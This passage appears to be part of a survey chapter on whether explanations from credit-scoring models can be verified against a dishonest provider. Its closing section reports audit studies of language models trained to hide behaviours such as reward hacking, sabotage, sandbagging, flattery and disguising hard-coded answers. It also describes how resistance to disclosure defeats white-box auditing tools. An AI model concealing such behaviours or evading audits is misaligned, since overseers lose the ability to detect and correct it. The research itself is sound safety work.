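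The general proof works the same way. It starts with any differentiable model $g$ that gives the applicant the right score, and with $n$ other people drawn at random. If the features vary continuously, none of them will have exactly her values, so there is a gap around her. Inside that gap, $g$ can be changed so that its slope at her point matches that of $f$. The altered model belongs to $\mathcal F_{\text{explain}}$ and matches the coin tosses as well as $g$ did, because it gives the $n$ people the same scores. The two sets therefore have the same complexity.

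A limit on how fast the slope can change blocks this move. In the example, the slope of $\tilde g$ falls from 1 to −1 within £100. Suppose the examiner knows that the slope changes by at most $\beta$ per unit of income. Then for someone who earns $d$ more than the applicant,

$$-0.2+d-\tfrac{\beta}{2}d^2\;\le\; f(0.3+d)\;\le\;-0.2+d+\tfrac{\beta}{2}d^2$$

With $\beta=2$, every model that fits the explanation refuses people who earn between £30,000 and £47,000 and approves someone who earns £58,000. The theorem assumes a limit on the slope and on how fast the slope changes, and Günther and colleagues note that limiting the slope alone would not be enough.

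### Results for the other explainers

They prove similar results for SHAP, counterfactuals and anchors. An anchor consists of a rule that the applicant satisfies, such as "income below £35,000 and less than two years in the job", and the rule's precision, which is the share of people satisfying the rule who get the same decision as she does.

| Explanation | Not informative for | Informative for |
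| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | All differentiable functions; polynomials of any degree | Functions with limited slope and limited change of slope; polynomials with limited degree and coefficients |
| Marginal SHAP | Decision trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth |
| Anchor with exceptions | Trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth |
| Any counterfactual | Trees of any depth; all continuous or differentiable functions | Trees of limited depth; Lipschitz functions, if the bank also gives the counterfactual's score |
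| Anchor without exceptions | – | Trees of any depth |
| Nearest counterfactual | – | Trees of any depth; all continuous or differentiable functions |

The SHAP result is the least obvious, because SHAP runs the model on inputs from all over the feature space. But apart from the model's overall average, SHAP's credits depend only on inputs that share at least one exact value with the applicant. With continuous features, a randomly drawn person shares none. A deep enough tree can therefore give those people any outputs and adjust its outputs elsewhere to keep the average right.

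The same holds for generalized additive models, which compute a separate contribution from each feature and add them up. Marginal SHAP correctly recovers each contribution minus its average, so it would do very well in a method-level test. But if the contributions come from trees of unlimited depth, knowing the correct contribution of a £30,000 income doesn't let you predict the contribution of a £30,001 income.

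Limiting a tree's depth helps because a tree with at most three questions on any path has at most eight end points, or leaves, and everyone must fall into one of them. A counterfactual shows that at least one leaf gives the opposite decision, so fewer leaves are available to match the coin tosses.

A Lipschitz function is one whose output changes by at most a fixed amount $L$ per unit of input. Suppose the limit is 0.05 per £1,000, and the bank reports that the applicant would have scored 0.2 with an income of £45,000. Then any income within £4,000 of that would also get her the loan, if nothing else changed. The theorem needs the score because, if the bank says only that she would have been approved, the score might have been 0.0001, which guarantees approval only within £2.

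The title of Günther and colleagues' paper says informative explanations exist only for simple functions, but the last two rows of the table are exceptions. An anchor without exceptions is informative even for trees of unlimited depth, because it covers everyone who satisfies the rule. The nearest counterfactual also covers a whole region, since everyone closer to the applicant than the counterfactual is must get the same decision as she did. However, practical programs rarely provide either, and they don't guarantee that the counterfactual they find is the nearest.

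### Explanations that hold across a neighbourhood

These exceptions suggest leaving the model alone and asking for more from the explanation. A "locally stable" explanation consists of an ordinary explanation $E(f,x_0)$ and two numbers, $r$ and $\delta$. The provider attests that for any two inputs $x$ and $y$ within distance $r$ of the applicant,

$$\lVert E(f,x)-E(f,y)\rVert\le\delta\,\lVert x-y\rVert$$

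In the loan example, the bank might attest to $r=0.05$ and $\delta=2$. This means that between £25,000 and £35,000 the slope stays between 0.9 and 1.1, which rules out $\tilde g$. The bank doesn't have to disclose how its model behaves outside this range. Günther and colleagues prove that locally stable gradients are informative for all differentiable functions with limited slopes, even though plain gradients are not informative for this class.

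However, the theorem holds for any positive $r$ and $\delta$, even unhelpful ones. A bank that used $\tilde g$ could truthfully attest to a radius of £1 with $\delta=240$, since the slope barely changes over that distance. The explanation would then be informative by the definition, but the applicant would still not know that the bank refuses everyone above £10,000. A regulator would have to set a minimum radius and a maximum $\delta$. The minimum radius should probably be large enough to include a useful number of real applicants.

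### Whether complexity measures the right thing

The definition has a similar weakness when the restriction is on the model. It requires only that complexity fall, by any amount. If $\beta=4$ in the loan example, the gradient still counts as informative, but the lower bound on the score never rises above −0.075, so the applicant can no longer infer that any increase in income would get her the loan. Günther and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet say which values of $\beta$ are useful in practice, and that they need a way to measure how much information an explanation gives.

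The definition can also miss information. Suppose an anchor truthfully reports that 99 per cent of the people who satisfy a rule get approved. For trees of unlimited depth, this counts as no information, because Rademacher complexity is calculated by selecting the best model in the class after the people have been drawn, and a deep tree can put all $n$ of them among the 1 per cent of exceptions. But the bank chose its model beforehand, so an examiner who picks someone at random from those the rule covers and predicts an approval will be right 99 times in 100. The paper therefore goes too far when it concludes that nobody can deduce "any tangible information" from such explanations.

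The stricter standard makes some sense in an adversarial context, because the same anchor would also be true of a model that refused everyone in a minority that makes up 1 per cent of the people the rule covers.

Whether an explanation is useful also depends on who reads it. If a letter truthfully tells an applicant that she would have got the loan with an income of £45,000, she can act on that, provided the bank keeps its model. Under the theorem, this explanation counts as having no value because it tells her the decision for only one exact set of values, which a randomly drawn person has no chance of matching if features are continuous. The proofs don't apply directly to much real data, because banks record ages in whole years and many incomes are round numbers.

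Hullman, Guo and Ustun (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, propose measuring an explanation by how much it improves the decisions of the person who receives it. By that standard, the 99 per cent anchor could be very useful. Complexity is still a reasonable choice for an examiner who wants to learn about the whole model. AIhub's *A learning theoretic perspective on local explainability* (2021) describes earlier work that used complexity to connect how well a model generalises with how well simple local approximations, such as LIME's, fit it.

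### Who checks that the model is simple

All the positive results assume that the examiner knows which class the model belongs to. If she has only the bank's word for it, the explanation is no more reliable than that assurance. She can't confirm the class by querying the model, because the argument about $\tilde g$ applies here too. Any finite set of answers that fits a smooth model also fits one with narrow bumps between the inputs she tried. Queries can disprove a claim of smoothness, though. If the bank attests that scores change by at most 0.05 per £1,000, and two otherwise identical applicants £1,000 apart get scores that differ by 0.3, she has shown that the claim is false.

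Disclosure makes some classes easy to check. Anyone with the code can count the questions in a decision tree. Limits on the slope or curvature of a large neural network are much harder to verify afterwards, so the developer would do better to build them in from the start. Günther and colleagues cite networks that other researchers trained to have a Lipschitz constant of 1. Zero-knowledge proofs may one day offer another way to verify such a property. A later section covers these proofs, as well as Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's bounds on how many explanations an examiner needs.

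Under this definition, an examiner who has the whole model can learn nothing new from an explanation, because her class $\mathcal F$ contains only $f$. Applicants still need explanations because they don't see the model. It would be sensible for a regulator to inspect the model and certify its class, so that applicants can rely on what their letters imply.

### Models that people can read

If an examiner is going to inspect the model anyway, the bank could use one that she can understand without an explainer. Rudin (2018) argued for this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. Rudin calls a model interpretable if it has a restricted form, such as a short list of rules or a sum of a few terms, that makes it useful to the people who need to understand it. Such a model provides its own explanation, which is faithful because it is the calculation that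 produced the decision.

Requiring that people be able to follow a model's reasoning is stricter than limiting its complexity. A neural network with low curvature might meet the conditions of the theorem about gradients even though nobody could follow its reasoning.

Rudin's main argument against explaining black boxes is that the explanations must be wrong somewhere, since an explanation that matched the model everywhere would be the model. This argument applies to an explainer that builds a simpler copy of the whole model, but not to a counterfactual, which can be entirely true because it is a claim about only one other input. For counterfactuals, the theorems of Günther and her co-authors are more useful, because they assume the explanation is true and show what follows from it.

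Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that the linear model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that COMPAS might use only features such as age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. A model that imitates COMPAS well could then use race even though COMPAS does not. Outsiders couldn't check which features COMPAS uses because the program is secret.

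Rudin reports that a model with three rules, based on age and past crimes, predicts new arrests about as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 inputs. Having so many inputs makes data-entry errors more likely. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of entries independently, about 73 per cent of the forms will contain at least one mistake. COMPAS also ignores how serious the current crime is. Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this, though they would see at once if a three-rule model left it out.

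*Trust in AI* (2022) argues that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust, and that interacting with the model as a black box is both necessary and sufficient. But it grants that interpretability lets people judge a model with less data. This matters most for rules that affect very few people, because random audits usually miss them but anyone reading a short list of rules would see them.

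### Readable models and a dishonest provider

A readable model also gives an examiner a simple way to check whether a bank is running the model it disclosed. She can work out what the disclosed rules imply for any applicant and compare the result with the bank's decision. Each customer who shares an application and the bank's letter gives her another case to check. With a black box, she would need to collect canaries first.

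The bank can still choose among readable models. In the military service example, "approve people who have served" is a simple rule, and it approves exactly the same people as "approve men". The bank can choose the more respectable rule, but because the model is readable, everyone can see that military service decides the outcome and ask why it should.

This protection depends on people being able to read the whole calculation. In some neural networks that developers call interpretable, people can read only the last step. A prototype-based network, for example, classifies a picture by comparing parts of it with stored examples, and shows those examples as its reasons. Baniecki and Biecek (2025) found in *Birds look like cars* that a dishonest provider can make such networks display misleading reasons. They trace the weakness to how these networks judge similarity, which is by comparing long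 lists of numbers computed from the pictures. Two pictures with similar numbers may not look alike to a person. People may miss this because they tend to see the resemblance that the explanation leads them to expect.

Hoffmann and colleagues raised doubts about prototype-based networks in 2021. Those doubts don't apply to a list of three rules, which has no hidden step to manipulate. A regulator therefore can't accept that a model is "interpretable by design" without looking at which parts of its calculation a person can check.

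### What the restriction would cost

A bank may object that a readable model is easy to copy. Rudin considers this commercial concern the biggest obstacle to her proposal, since a company can hardly charge for each prediction of a rule that fits on a card. She sees policy as the only way around it. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) warns that firms may stay with black boxes because faithful explanations of a simple model would help competitors reconstruct it. The paper proposes models that explain each decision completely without letting outsiders recover the whole model from a few queries. Customers could then no longer check the bank's decisions against published rules, but an examiner could still check them if the bank disclosed the model to her in confidence.

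The other drawback is a possible loss of accuracy. Post-hoc explainers became popular partly because they work with any model, so developers don't have to give up a more accurate one. Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for tables of meaningful features such as income or age. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 per cent on a fixed data set. Her team gained more by interpreting the results, which helped them find and correct errors in the data. She had not yet come across a high-stakes problem that required a complete black box, although she allowed that one might exist.

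Her evidence comes mostly from problems she worked on herself, and other data are less favourable. In the diabetes experiment by Bordt and his co-authors, the random forest was three percentage points more accurate than the linear regression. Whether that gain justifies losing a readable model depends on how much a wrong decision would harm the patient.

For images, restricting curvature may reduce accuracy less than requiring readable rules. Günther and colleagues point to accurate image classifiers with low curvature, and to experiments in which the gradients of robust networks make more sense to people than those of ordinary ones. But they also conclude that if networks with low curvature can do something as complicated as recognising images, the class of such networks is itself still complicated, and a gradient may reveal rather little about which of them the provider is using.

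## Whether an outside examiner can check an explanation

Günther and colleagues write that it should ideally be possible, at least in principle, to verify or contest an explanation. Decision-level evaluation depends on this, because it judges the explainer together with the bank's own model and is useful only if an examiner can do it with the access she has. People who favour testing the two together tend to assume that she can. Bordt and his co-authors think that an examiner with enough access to test them together would learn more by testing the decisions.

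### Comparing explanations with decisions

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg treat an explanation for applicant $x$ as a region $R_x$ around her and a simple rule $g_x$ that is supposed to reproduce the model's decisions inside the region. If a letter amounts to "we refuse people who earn less than £35,000 and have been in their job for under two years", the region contains everyone who fits that description, and the rule is "refuse". For LIME or a gradient, the region is roughly a small ball around the applicant, and the rule is linear.

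The local loss is the share of people in the region for whom the rule gives the wrong decision:

$$L(E,f,x)=\Pr_{x'}\big[g_x(x')\neq f(x')\;\big|\;x'\in R_x\big]$$

If the bank in fact approved 5 per cent of the people who fit the description, the local loss is 0.05. The examiner then picks a threshold $\gamma$ for the loss she will tolerate, and asks how many applicants got an explanation that reaches or exceeds it:

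$$L_\gamma(E,f)=\Pr_x\big[L(E,f,x)\ge\gamma\big]$$

The average loss would be simpler than $L_\gamma$, but it doesn't distinguish small errors in everyone's explanation from large errors in a few. It is 0.01 if every applicant's explanation is wrong on 1 per cent of its region, and also if 2 per cent of applicants get explanations that are wrong on half of their region and the rest get correct ones. With $\gamma=0.1$, $L_\gamma$ is 0 in the first case and 0.02 in the second.

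The examiner estimates $L_\gamma$ from $n$ people drawn at random from the population, with the model's decision and the explanation for each. She can't choose the people or see the code. A consumer group that collects its members' letters is in about this position. She can test a letter only by finding other people in her sample who fall inside its region, so the most important quantity is $\lambda$, the share of the population that the smallest region contains. A provider can always get a local loss of zero by making the region contain only the applicant, but then the explanation adds nothing to the decision.

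### How many explained decisions the examiner needs

If the explanations divide the applicants into many small regions and the examiner has one person from each, she can't tell the following two cases apart. In the first, half the rules are always right and the other half are wrong for 20 per cent of the people in their region. In the second, every rule is wrong for 10 per cent. With $\gamma=0.15$, half the explanations are unacceptable in the first case and none are in the second. But in both cases the examiner finds that about one person in ten contradicts the rule for their region.

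She could tell the two worlds apart if she had two people from each region. Both people would contradict the rule in 2 per cent of regions in the first world and 1 per cent in the second. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's proof uses pairs of worlds that are harder to separate, with error rates balanced so that even seeing several people from the same region doesn't help her tell them apart. If she wants her estimate to be accurate to within 0.02, even eleven people from a region don't help.

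The lower bound follows from how rarely that many people land in one small region. Let $\varepsilon$ be the larger of two tolerances, one for the estimate itself and one for the threshold $\gamma$ (as a proportion of $\gamma$). With the constants that appear in the proof, there is a model and an explainer for which the examiner's estimate is wrong at least a third of the time whenever

$$n\le\frac{1}{2592\,\varepsilon\,\lambda^{\,1-8\varepsilon}}$$

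This holds for any method of estimating $L_\gamma$, as long as $\varepsilon$ is below $1/48$, $\gamma$ is below $1/3$, and $\lambda$ is small compared with the tolerance. The population must also have some continuous variation, since otherwise many people could share exactly the same values.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg show how small the regions can be with an example where the data lie on three spheres, one just inside the next. The model gives one decision on the middle sphere and the opposite decision on the other two. To explain a decision at a point on the outer sphere, an explainer might use a linear rule that applies within a ball around that point. A large ball includes so much of the curved surfaces that no linear rule fits. They prove that either the rule is wrong for at least a sixth of the ball, or the ball contains at most $3^{1-d}$ of the population, where $d$ is the number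 of features.

Putting that share into the lower bound with $\varepsilon=0.02$ gives these numbers:

| Features | Share of the population in a region | Explained decisions that are still too few |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 | 1 in 4.8 million | 7,900 |
| 20 | 1 in 1.2 billion | 790,000 |
| 25 | 1 in 280 billion | 80 million |
| 30 | 1 in 69 trillion | 8.1 billion |

The German Credit data have 20 features. If they had 30, the examiner would need more than 8 billion explained decisions. An image has thousands of features, so the examiner would need far more.

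The table combines two separate results, so it is an illustration, not a theorem about the spheres. The lower bound also applies to the worst model and explainer for each region size, and an honest bank's model and explainer might be easier to check. In an adversarial context, the worst case is the right one to consider because the bank chooses the model.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg also give a procedure that works when the regions are large. The examiner sets aside some of her sample as the people whose explanations she will check. For each of them, she looks for people in the rest of the sample who fall inside the region. If there are enough, she counts how many contradict the rule, and finally reports the share of checked explanations whose error rate exceeds $\gamma$. Up to logarithmic factors, the number of explained decisions this needs is at most

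$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon_2^2}+\frac{1}{\lambda\,\gamma^2\varepsilon_1^2}$$

where $\varepsilon_1$ is the tolerance for the threshold and $\varepsilon_2$ the tolerance for the estimate. The first term pays for the explanations she checks and the second for the people she checks them against. As in the lower bound, the number grows roughly in proportion to $1/\lambda$, so region size really is what decides whether an examiner can do this.

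The two bounds match only in that respect. At the tolerance used in the table, with $\gamma=0.1$ and 95 per cent confidence, the procedure requires about 1.5 million people in every region, while the lower bound is based on twelve. The true requirement could be almost anywhere between them.

A much rougher audit is feasible. Suppose every region contains at least a tenth of the population and the examiner will tolerate a loss of 0.2. She accepts an error of 0.1 in her estimate and lets the procedure misjudge explanations with a loss between 0.1 and 0.3. Under the full formula, she then needs about 117,000 explained decisions, roughly 33,000 to check and 84,000 to check them against. A more careful count of how many people fall in each region reduces the 84,000 to about 6,500. A regulator could get that many records from a large bank, but a group of refused applicants probably could not.

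So the result is less discouraging for auditing a bank that sends short letters about two or three features than for auditing an image classifier. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg say that anchors can be checked on tables with few features. They claim that regions are often far too small in practice, based on the spheres and on an argument that a saliency map is so specific to one picture that its implied linear rule would hardly work on any other. They did not measure $\lambda$ for explanations that real lenders send, and doing so would be useful.

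The result also assumes that the examiner cannot choose which inputs to test. If she can submit her own, about 185 inputs inside a region are enough to estimate the rule's error rate there to within 0.1 with 95 per cent confidence, however small the region is. But if the region contains only one person in a billion, almost all of these would be off-data inputs, and the bank can choose what its model returns for them without affecting any customer. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that the only way forward is to give the examiner more access, perhaps to the model's parameters or the training data, but they leave open which kind of access would be enough.

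### A small loss can still mislead

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg call passing this kind of audit necessary but not sufficient for trusting a provider, because a provider can achieve a small local loss and still give explanations that mislead "in some other targeted manner".

For example, the bank that refuses people for low income and also for living in certain postcodes could say, "We refuse people who earn less than £35,000." This is true of everyone in the explanation's region, so its local loss is exactly zero, and the postcode rule remains hidden. If the overall figure, $L_\gamma$, is 0.02, the examiner may be satisfied that 98 per cent of applicants got acceptable explanations, but the other 2 per cent could all belong to one minority.

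SHAP falls outside this framework because its credits don't come with a region or a local rule that the examiner could compare with decisions. She might still hope to learn something about the model from the credits if the bank has computed them correctly.

### What correct credits reveal about the model

*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that an examiner who uses feature attributions to answer a question about a model may do no better than random guessing. The result applies to attribution methods that satisfy completeness and linearity, such as SHAP and integrated gradients.

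The reason is easiest to see with one feature. Suppose a bank scores applicants by income alone and the average score is 0.5. An applicant who earns £30,000 scores 0.2. Completeness requires her income to get a credit of $0.2-0.5=-0.3$, whatever the rest of the model looks like. Now the examiner asks whether earning another £5,000 would raise the applicant's score. Here are two models the bank might be using:

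| | Score at £25,000 | Score at £30,000 | Score at £35,000 | Average score | Credit for income |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| Model B | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.5 | −0.3 |

The answer is yes for A and no for B. Both averages can be 0.5 because the scores of people who earn much more or much less can offset any difference. The credit is correct and identical in both cases, so the examiner cannot use it to tell the two models apart.

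With more than one feature, the argument uses models that add up a separate contribution from each. Because the explainer is linear, it can treat each contribution separately, and SHAP and integrated gradients credit each feature with its own contribution. The calculation for income can then be repeated for every feature, so the bank's model can behave in any way near the applicant without changing any of the credits.

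The theorem states this in terms of a test, a rule that turns the credits into a yes or a no and may include some randomness. Let $\mathcal F_1$ be the models for which the true answer is yes and $\mathcal F_0$ those for which it is no. Sensitivity is the chance that the test correctly answers yes, for whichever model in $\mathcal F_1$ makes that chance lowest. Specificity is the same for a correct no:

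$$\text{Sens}=\inf_{f\in\mathcal F_1}\Pr[\text{test answers yes}],\qquad \text{Spec}=\inf_{f\in\mathcal F_0}\Pr[\text{test answers no}]$$

If the test answers yes with probability $p$ when it receives a credit of −0.3, then model A limits the sensitivity to $p$ and model B limits the specificity to $1-p$. Therefore

$$\text{Sens}+\text{Spec}\le 1$$

Someone who ignores the credits and answers yes with probability $p$ already gets a total of exactly 1. A perfect test would get 2.

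Completeness gives a credit's size and sign their meaning, so it seemed useful when testers were comparing explainers. But complete credits compare the applicant with the reference data, while the examiner is asking what happens near the applicant. The plain gradient is not complete, so the theorem doesn't cover it, and Bilodeau and colleagues show that it can succeed on sufficiently local questions. For models A and B, the gradient's sign is enough to tell whether a small rise in income helps the applicant.

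### What the impossibility result assumes

The class of possible models has to be rich enough for a model's behaviour near the applicant to vary independently of its behaviour elsewhere. According to *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, neural networks easily meet this condition. Linear models don't, so an examiner who knows that the bank's model is linear and that the average income is £50,000 can learn from the explanation. If income gets a credit of −0.3 for someone earning £20,000 less than the average, each extra £1,000 adds 0.015 to the score. This fits Günther and colleagues' finding that explanations become informative only when the examiner already knows something about the model.

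The question must also be about how the model behaves near one input. Credits from a complete method do answer some other questions, such as how much the applicant's score differs from the average, because the credits add up to that difference by definition.

Sensitivity and specificity are worst-case figures. Most banks don't use models like B, in which earning more makes approval less likely, so for ordinary models a large negative credit for income may well be decent evidence that more income would help. A developer debugging her own model can reasonably use it as a hint. An examiner in an adversarial context can't assume the model is ordinary, and she would have less reason to examine it if she could.

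Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then querying the model. For the applicant above, the examiner submits the same application with an income of £35,000. The model returns a score of either 0.25 or 0.15, which answers her question.

To answer a question about a whole range of inputs, the examiner needs more queries and a guarantee about the model. Suppose she wants to know, to within 0.01, the highest score this applicant could reach with any income between £30,000 and £35,000. No finite number of queries can settle this if the score may jump between the incomes she tries. If she knows that the score changes by at most 0.05 per £1,000, 13 queries are enough, because they can be spaced so that every income in the range is within £200 of one she has tested. Testing every combination of 13 values for each of four features would take $13^4=28,561$ queries. Bilodeau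 and colleagues' own method also needs a limit on how fast the output can change, and the number of model evaluations it requires grows exponentially with the number of features. In their example, it takes about 20,000.

The examiner can therefore answer narrow questions easily, but broad ones only with difficulty. This is still better than relying on credits, which in the worst case don't let the examiner answer either kind. It also supports testing decisions, though that method still depends on the bank answering the queries truthfully.

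### Comparing the explanation's accuracy between groups

Some providers explain a whole model, rather than single decisions, by publishing a simple copy of it, such as a short decision tree. An examiner can measure the copy's fidelity, which is the share of people for whom it gives the same decision as the real model. But *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021) found that a copy can have high fidelity and still look much fairer than the model it explains, even when the examiner tests it on people the provider had not seen. The paper suggests looking at subgroups, where fidelity may be lower.

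Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues (2022), in *Washing The Unwashable*, turned that idea into a test called FRAUD-Detect, which measures how much the copy's fidelity differs between groups. Suppose a bank has 1,900 male applicants and 100 female ones, and its model approves 60 per cent of the men and 40 per cent of the women. The bank publishes a copy that agrees with the model about every man but approves 60 women instead of 40. The copy must differ from the model on at least 20 women, so its fidelity can be as high as 99 per cent overall but at most 80 per cent among women.

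When the groups are of similar size, the examiner should also count the copy's wrong refusals and wrong approvals separately in each group. If the model approves 600 of 1,000 men and 400 of 1,000 women, and the copy approves 500 of each, fidelity could still be 90 per cent in both groups. In that case, the copy's only errors would be refusing 100 men whom the model approved and approving 100 women whom the model refused. An honest copy with 90 per cent fidelity would usually make both kinds of error in both groups.

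Shamsabadi and colleagues report that the difference between groups was significantly larger for copies made to look fair than for honest copies, and that the test still worked against a provider who knew about it and tried to evade it. This is encouraging, but an experiment cannot guarantee that the test will work against every provider. An honest copy may also fit a minority less well because there were fewer people to learn from, so the examiner needs to know roughly how large a difference an honest copy can show.

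A pass shows that the copy reproduces the model's decisions about equally well for each group, but not that the model decides for the reasons the copy displays. In the military service example, the rule "approve people who have served" matches "approve men" perfectly for both sexes, so it would pass. The test also applies only to explanations that predict decisions for many people, not to a single list of SHAP credits.

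To run the test, the examiner needs the model's decisions and each person's group. From these she can calculate directly that the approval rates differ by 20 percentage points, whatever the copy shows, so she doesn't need the test to find the discrimination. The test does add evidence that the bank's account of its model is misleading, which may matter a great deal in court.

### Proving that the explainer ran correctly

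A bank can also give a false explanation without choosing a model that hides its behaviour. It can run LIME on a different model from the one that made the decision, or not run LIME at all. In *ExpProof*, Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025) built a system that rules this out while keeping the model secret. They object to checks that compare many explanations with many decisions, because an individual customer can't collect them and the whole burden falls on the customer, whereas ExpProof requires the bank to supply the proof.

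The bank first publishes a cryptographic commitment to its model's parameters. This short string reveals nothing about the parameters but keeps the bank from switching to others, because the bank can't find another set that fits it. The network's design is public. The bank can also commit to LIME's settings, or publish them.

When a customer applies, the bank returns the decision, the LIME explanation and a zero-knowledge proof that both came from the model the bank had committed to. LIME relies on randomly altered copies of the application, so a bank that chose the random numbers could keep trying new ones until it liked the explanation. ExpProof prevents this by combining a secret number that the bank committed to earlier with one that the customer sends. The copies are generated from the combined numbers, and the proof covers them.

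LIME then fits a linear model to the copies. In Yadav and colleagues' method, the bank supplies the finished weights and some extra numbers that put a limit on how much better any other weights could fit. The proof only has to show that this limit is small, which can be easier than proving each step of the fitting.

Yadav and colleagues tested the system on three data sets, including German Credit. With standard LIME and 300 altered copies, generating a proof took up to about a minute and a half on a server with 64 processors. Checking it took at most 0.12 seconds, and the proof was 13 kilobytes, so a customer could check it on a phone. The networks were very small, though, with two layers of 16 units each, or a little over 600 parameters for the German Credit data. The proof software required rounding the parameters to four decimal places, which lowered accuracy by about one percentage point.

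They also produced proofs for a variant of LIME designed for applicants far from the line between approval and refusal. All the altered copies near such an applicant get the same decision, so ordinary LIME has nothing to explain. The variant searches in several directions for a nearby input with the opposite decision and explains the model there. Its explanations were at least as accurate as those of standard LIME, but a proof took almost five minutes because it has to cover the search too.

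If the cryptography holds, the customer knows that the bank used the same model for everyone, that this model produced both her decision and her explanation, and that the bank ran the stated version of LIME correctly. The cryptography also helps an examiner who ignores explanations. Her main worry was that the provider might give her different answers from those its customers get, or replace the model after the audit. If she and the customers check their proofs against the same commitment, someone will notice if the bank does either.

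### Why a correct computation does not show good faith

A proof that the bank ran LIME correctly does not show that LIME's answer is faithful. Where the model's decision boundary curves sharply, even the best linear fit may be poor, and the proof will still pass. Yadav and colleagues measured faithfulness separately by sampling 1,000 points near the applicant and counting how often the linear model agreed with the real one. A bank could in principle prove this figure too, since it is also calculated from the model's outputs. Customers would then at least know how well their explanation fits the altered copies, although many of those copies may not resemble real applicants.

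Yadav and colleagues acknowledge a more serious gap. ExpProof can't prevent a provider from training a model to give harmless explanations for biased decisions and then committing to it. Every proof would be valid, because the bank would be running the agreed explainer on the agreed model. The commitment stops the bank from changing the model later but doesn't restrict which model it chooses at the start. Anyone who treats a valid proof as evidence of honesty could be worse off than without one, because they would be more likely to trust a misleading explanation.

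For this problem, they point to zero-knowledge proofs of training, which other researchers have developed. Such a proof can show that the committed parameters came from a particular training procedure run on particular data. If the procedure is ordinary, this rules out a model that the bank trained to mislead the explainer.

A proof of training doesn't exclude selection. A bank could still train a hundred models normally and commit to the one whose explanations it likes best, with a valid proof for that model. It could also leave sex out of the data, keep military service as a proxy for it, and honestly train a single model. To limit this, a regulator would have to make the bank commit to its data, features and training settings before seeing any explanations, and then allow it one run. Developers normally train many models and keep the best, so that rule would also make honest banks' models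 somewhat less accurate.

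## Whether tests carry over to models that conceal their behaviour

Defenders of method-level evaluation say the test set should include models that conceal their behaviour, to cover cases like the bank that picks its model with the explainer in mind. Researchers have mostly tried this with language models. Unlike a loan model, a language model can be asked why it gave an answer, and it will write a fluent reason that may be false. Examiners must check that explanation too, and if they believe it, they may stop investigating.

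### Audits of models with a known secret

Researchers can train a language model to have a particular behaviour, such as favouring one country's interests in policy questions, and check that the model rarely discloses it. In a blind test, an auditor who hasn't been told what the behaviour is investigates the model and tries to identify it. Researchers can measure how much a tool helps by comparing audits done with and without it. They call the test models "model organisms", after the mice and flies that biologists study in place of people.

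In a 2025 game, Marks and colleagues asked four teams of people to find a model's hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in the way its training rewarded it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found it. That is encouraging, but three successes in four are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 20 to 99 per cent, and the teams all studied the same model. They also can't repeat the game once they know the answer. In another 2025 game, auditors who could only query the models failed to identify those that deliberately underperformed on tests.

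An automated auditor can repeat a test as often as researchers like. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes one that holds hundreds of probing conversations with a model in parallel and that found 7 of 10 planted behaviours.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, used models that sabotaged Anthropic's work but had not been trained to hide it. A person working with an automated auditor identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of the two harmless models. An examiner who wants to rely on that result needs to know whether it also holds for models that hide their behaviour.

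### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, each with one of 14 behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in almost any conversation, while others appear only in particular situations. One behaviour is giving only positive feedback to Anthropic employees, and another is passing off hard-coded answers as complete solutions to impossible programming problems. The researchers made four versions for each behaviour. They taught it through either example conversations or documents describing it, and gave the model either weaker or stronger resistance to disclosing it.

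The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model. After a limited investigation, it named ten suspected behaviours, and the audit succeeded if a second model judged that any of them matched the planted one. The auditor ran 16 times on each model with each of 13 tool configurations, for a total of 11,648 audits.

With plain chat, the auditor succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time. Three black-box tools let it query the model in unusual ways. In text completion, the model continues a piece of ordinary text instead of answering a message. In user sampling, the model writes what the user would say next. In prefilling, the auditor supplies the first words of the model's answer. None of these helped when the auditor had to write every prompt itself, with success between 34.5 and 35.0 per cent. When another model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time, success rose to 58.0 per cent for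 text completion, 53.2 for user sampling and 51.6 for prefilling.

An examiner could use these tools without seeing the model's parameters. But customer chat windows usually don't offer text completion or prefilling, so the examiner would have to ask the provider for broader query access than customers get.

White-box tools work on a model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers as it runs. AuditBench includes five. A sparse autoencoder breaks activations down into labelled features, and the logit lens translates a middle layer's activations into the words they most favour. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The other two are forms of steering, which adds a fixed pattern to the activations to push the model towards, for instance, more honest answers. How much the five tools helped, on average, depended on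 the kind of test model:

| Behaviour planted with | Resistance to disclosing it | Change in success from white-box tools |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Documents | Weaker | +6.7 points |
| Conversations | Weaker | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | Stronger | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | Stronger | −3.8 points |

The models in the first and third rows were given the same 14 behaviours in the same way. A developer who tested white-box tools only on the first-row models would have recommended them, but they would have made her audits of the third-row models slightly worse. On the last-row models, 9 of the 12 added tools did worse than plain chat, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points.

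Even the gain in the first row may be slightly overstated, because Sheshadri and colleagues chose the tools' settings by trying them on 12 of the 28 models with weaker resistance, and the final scores include those 12.

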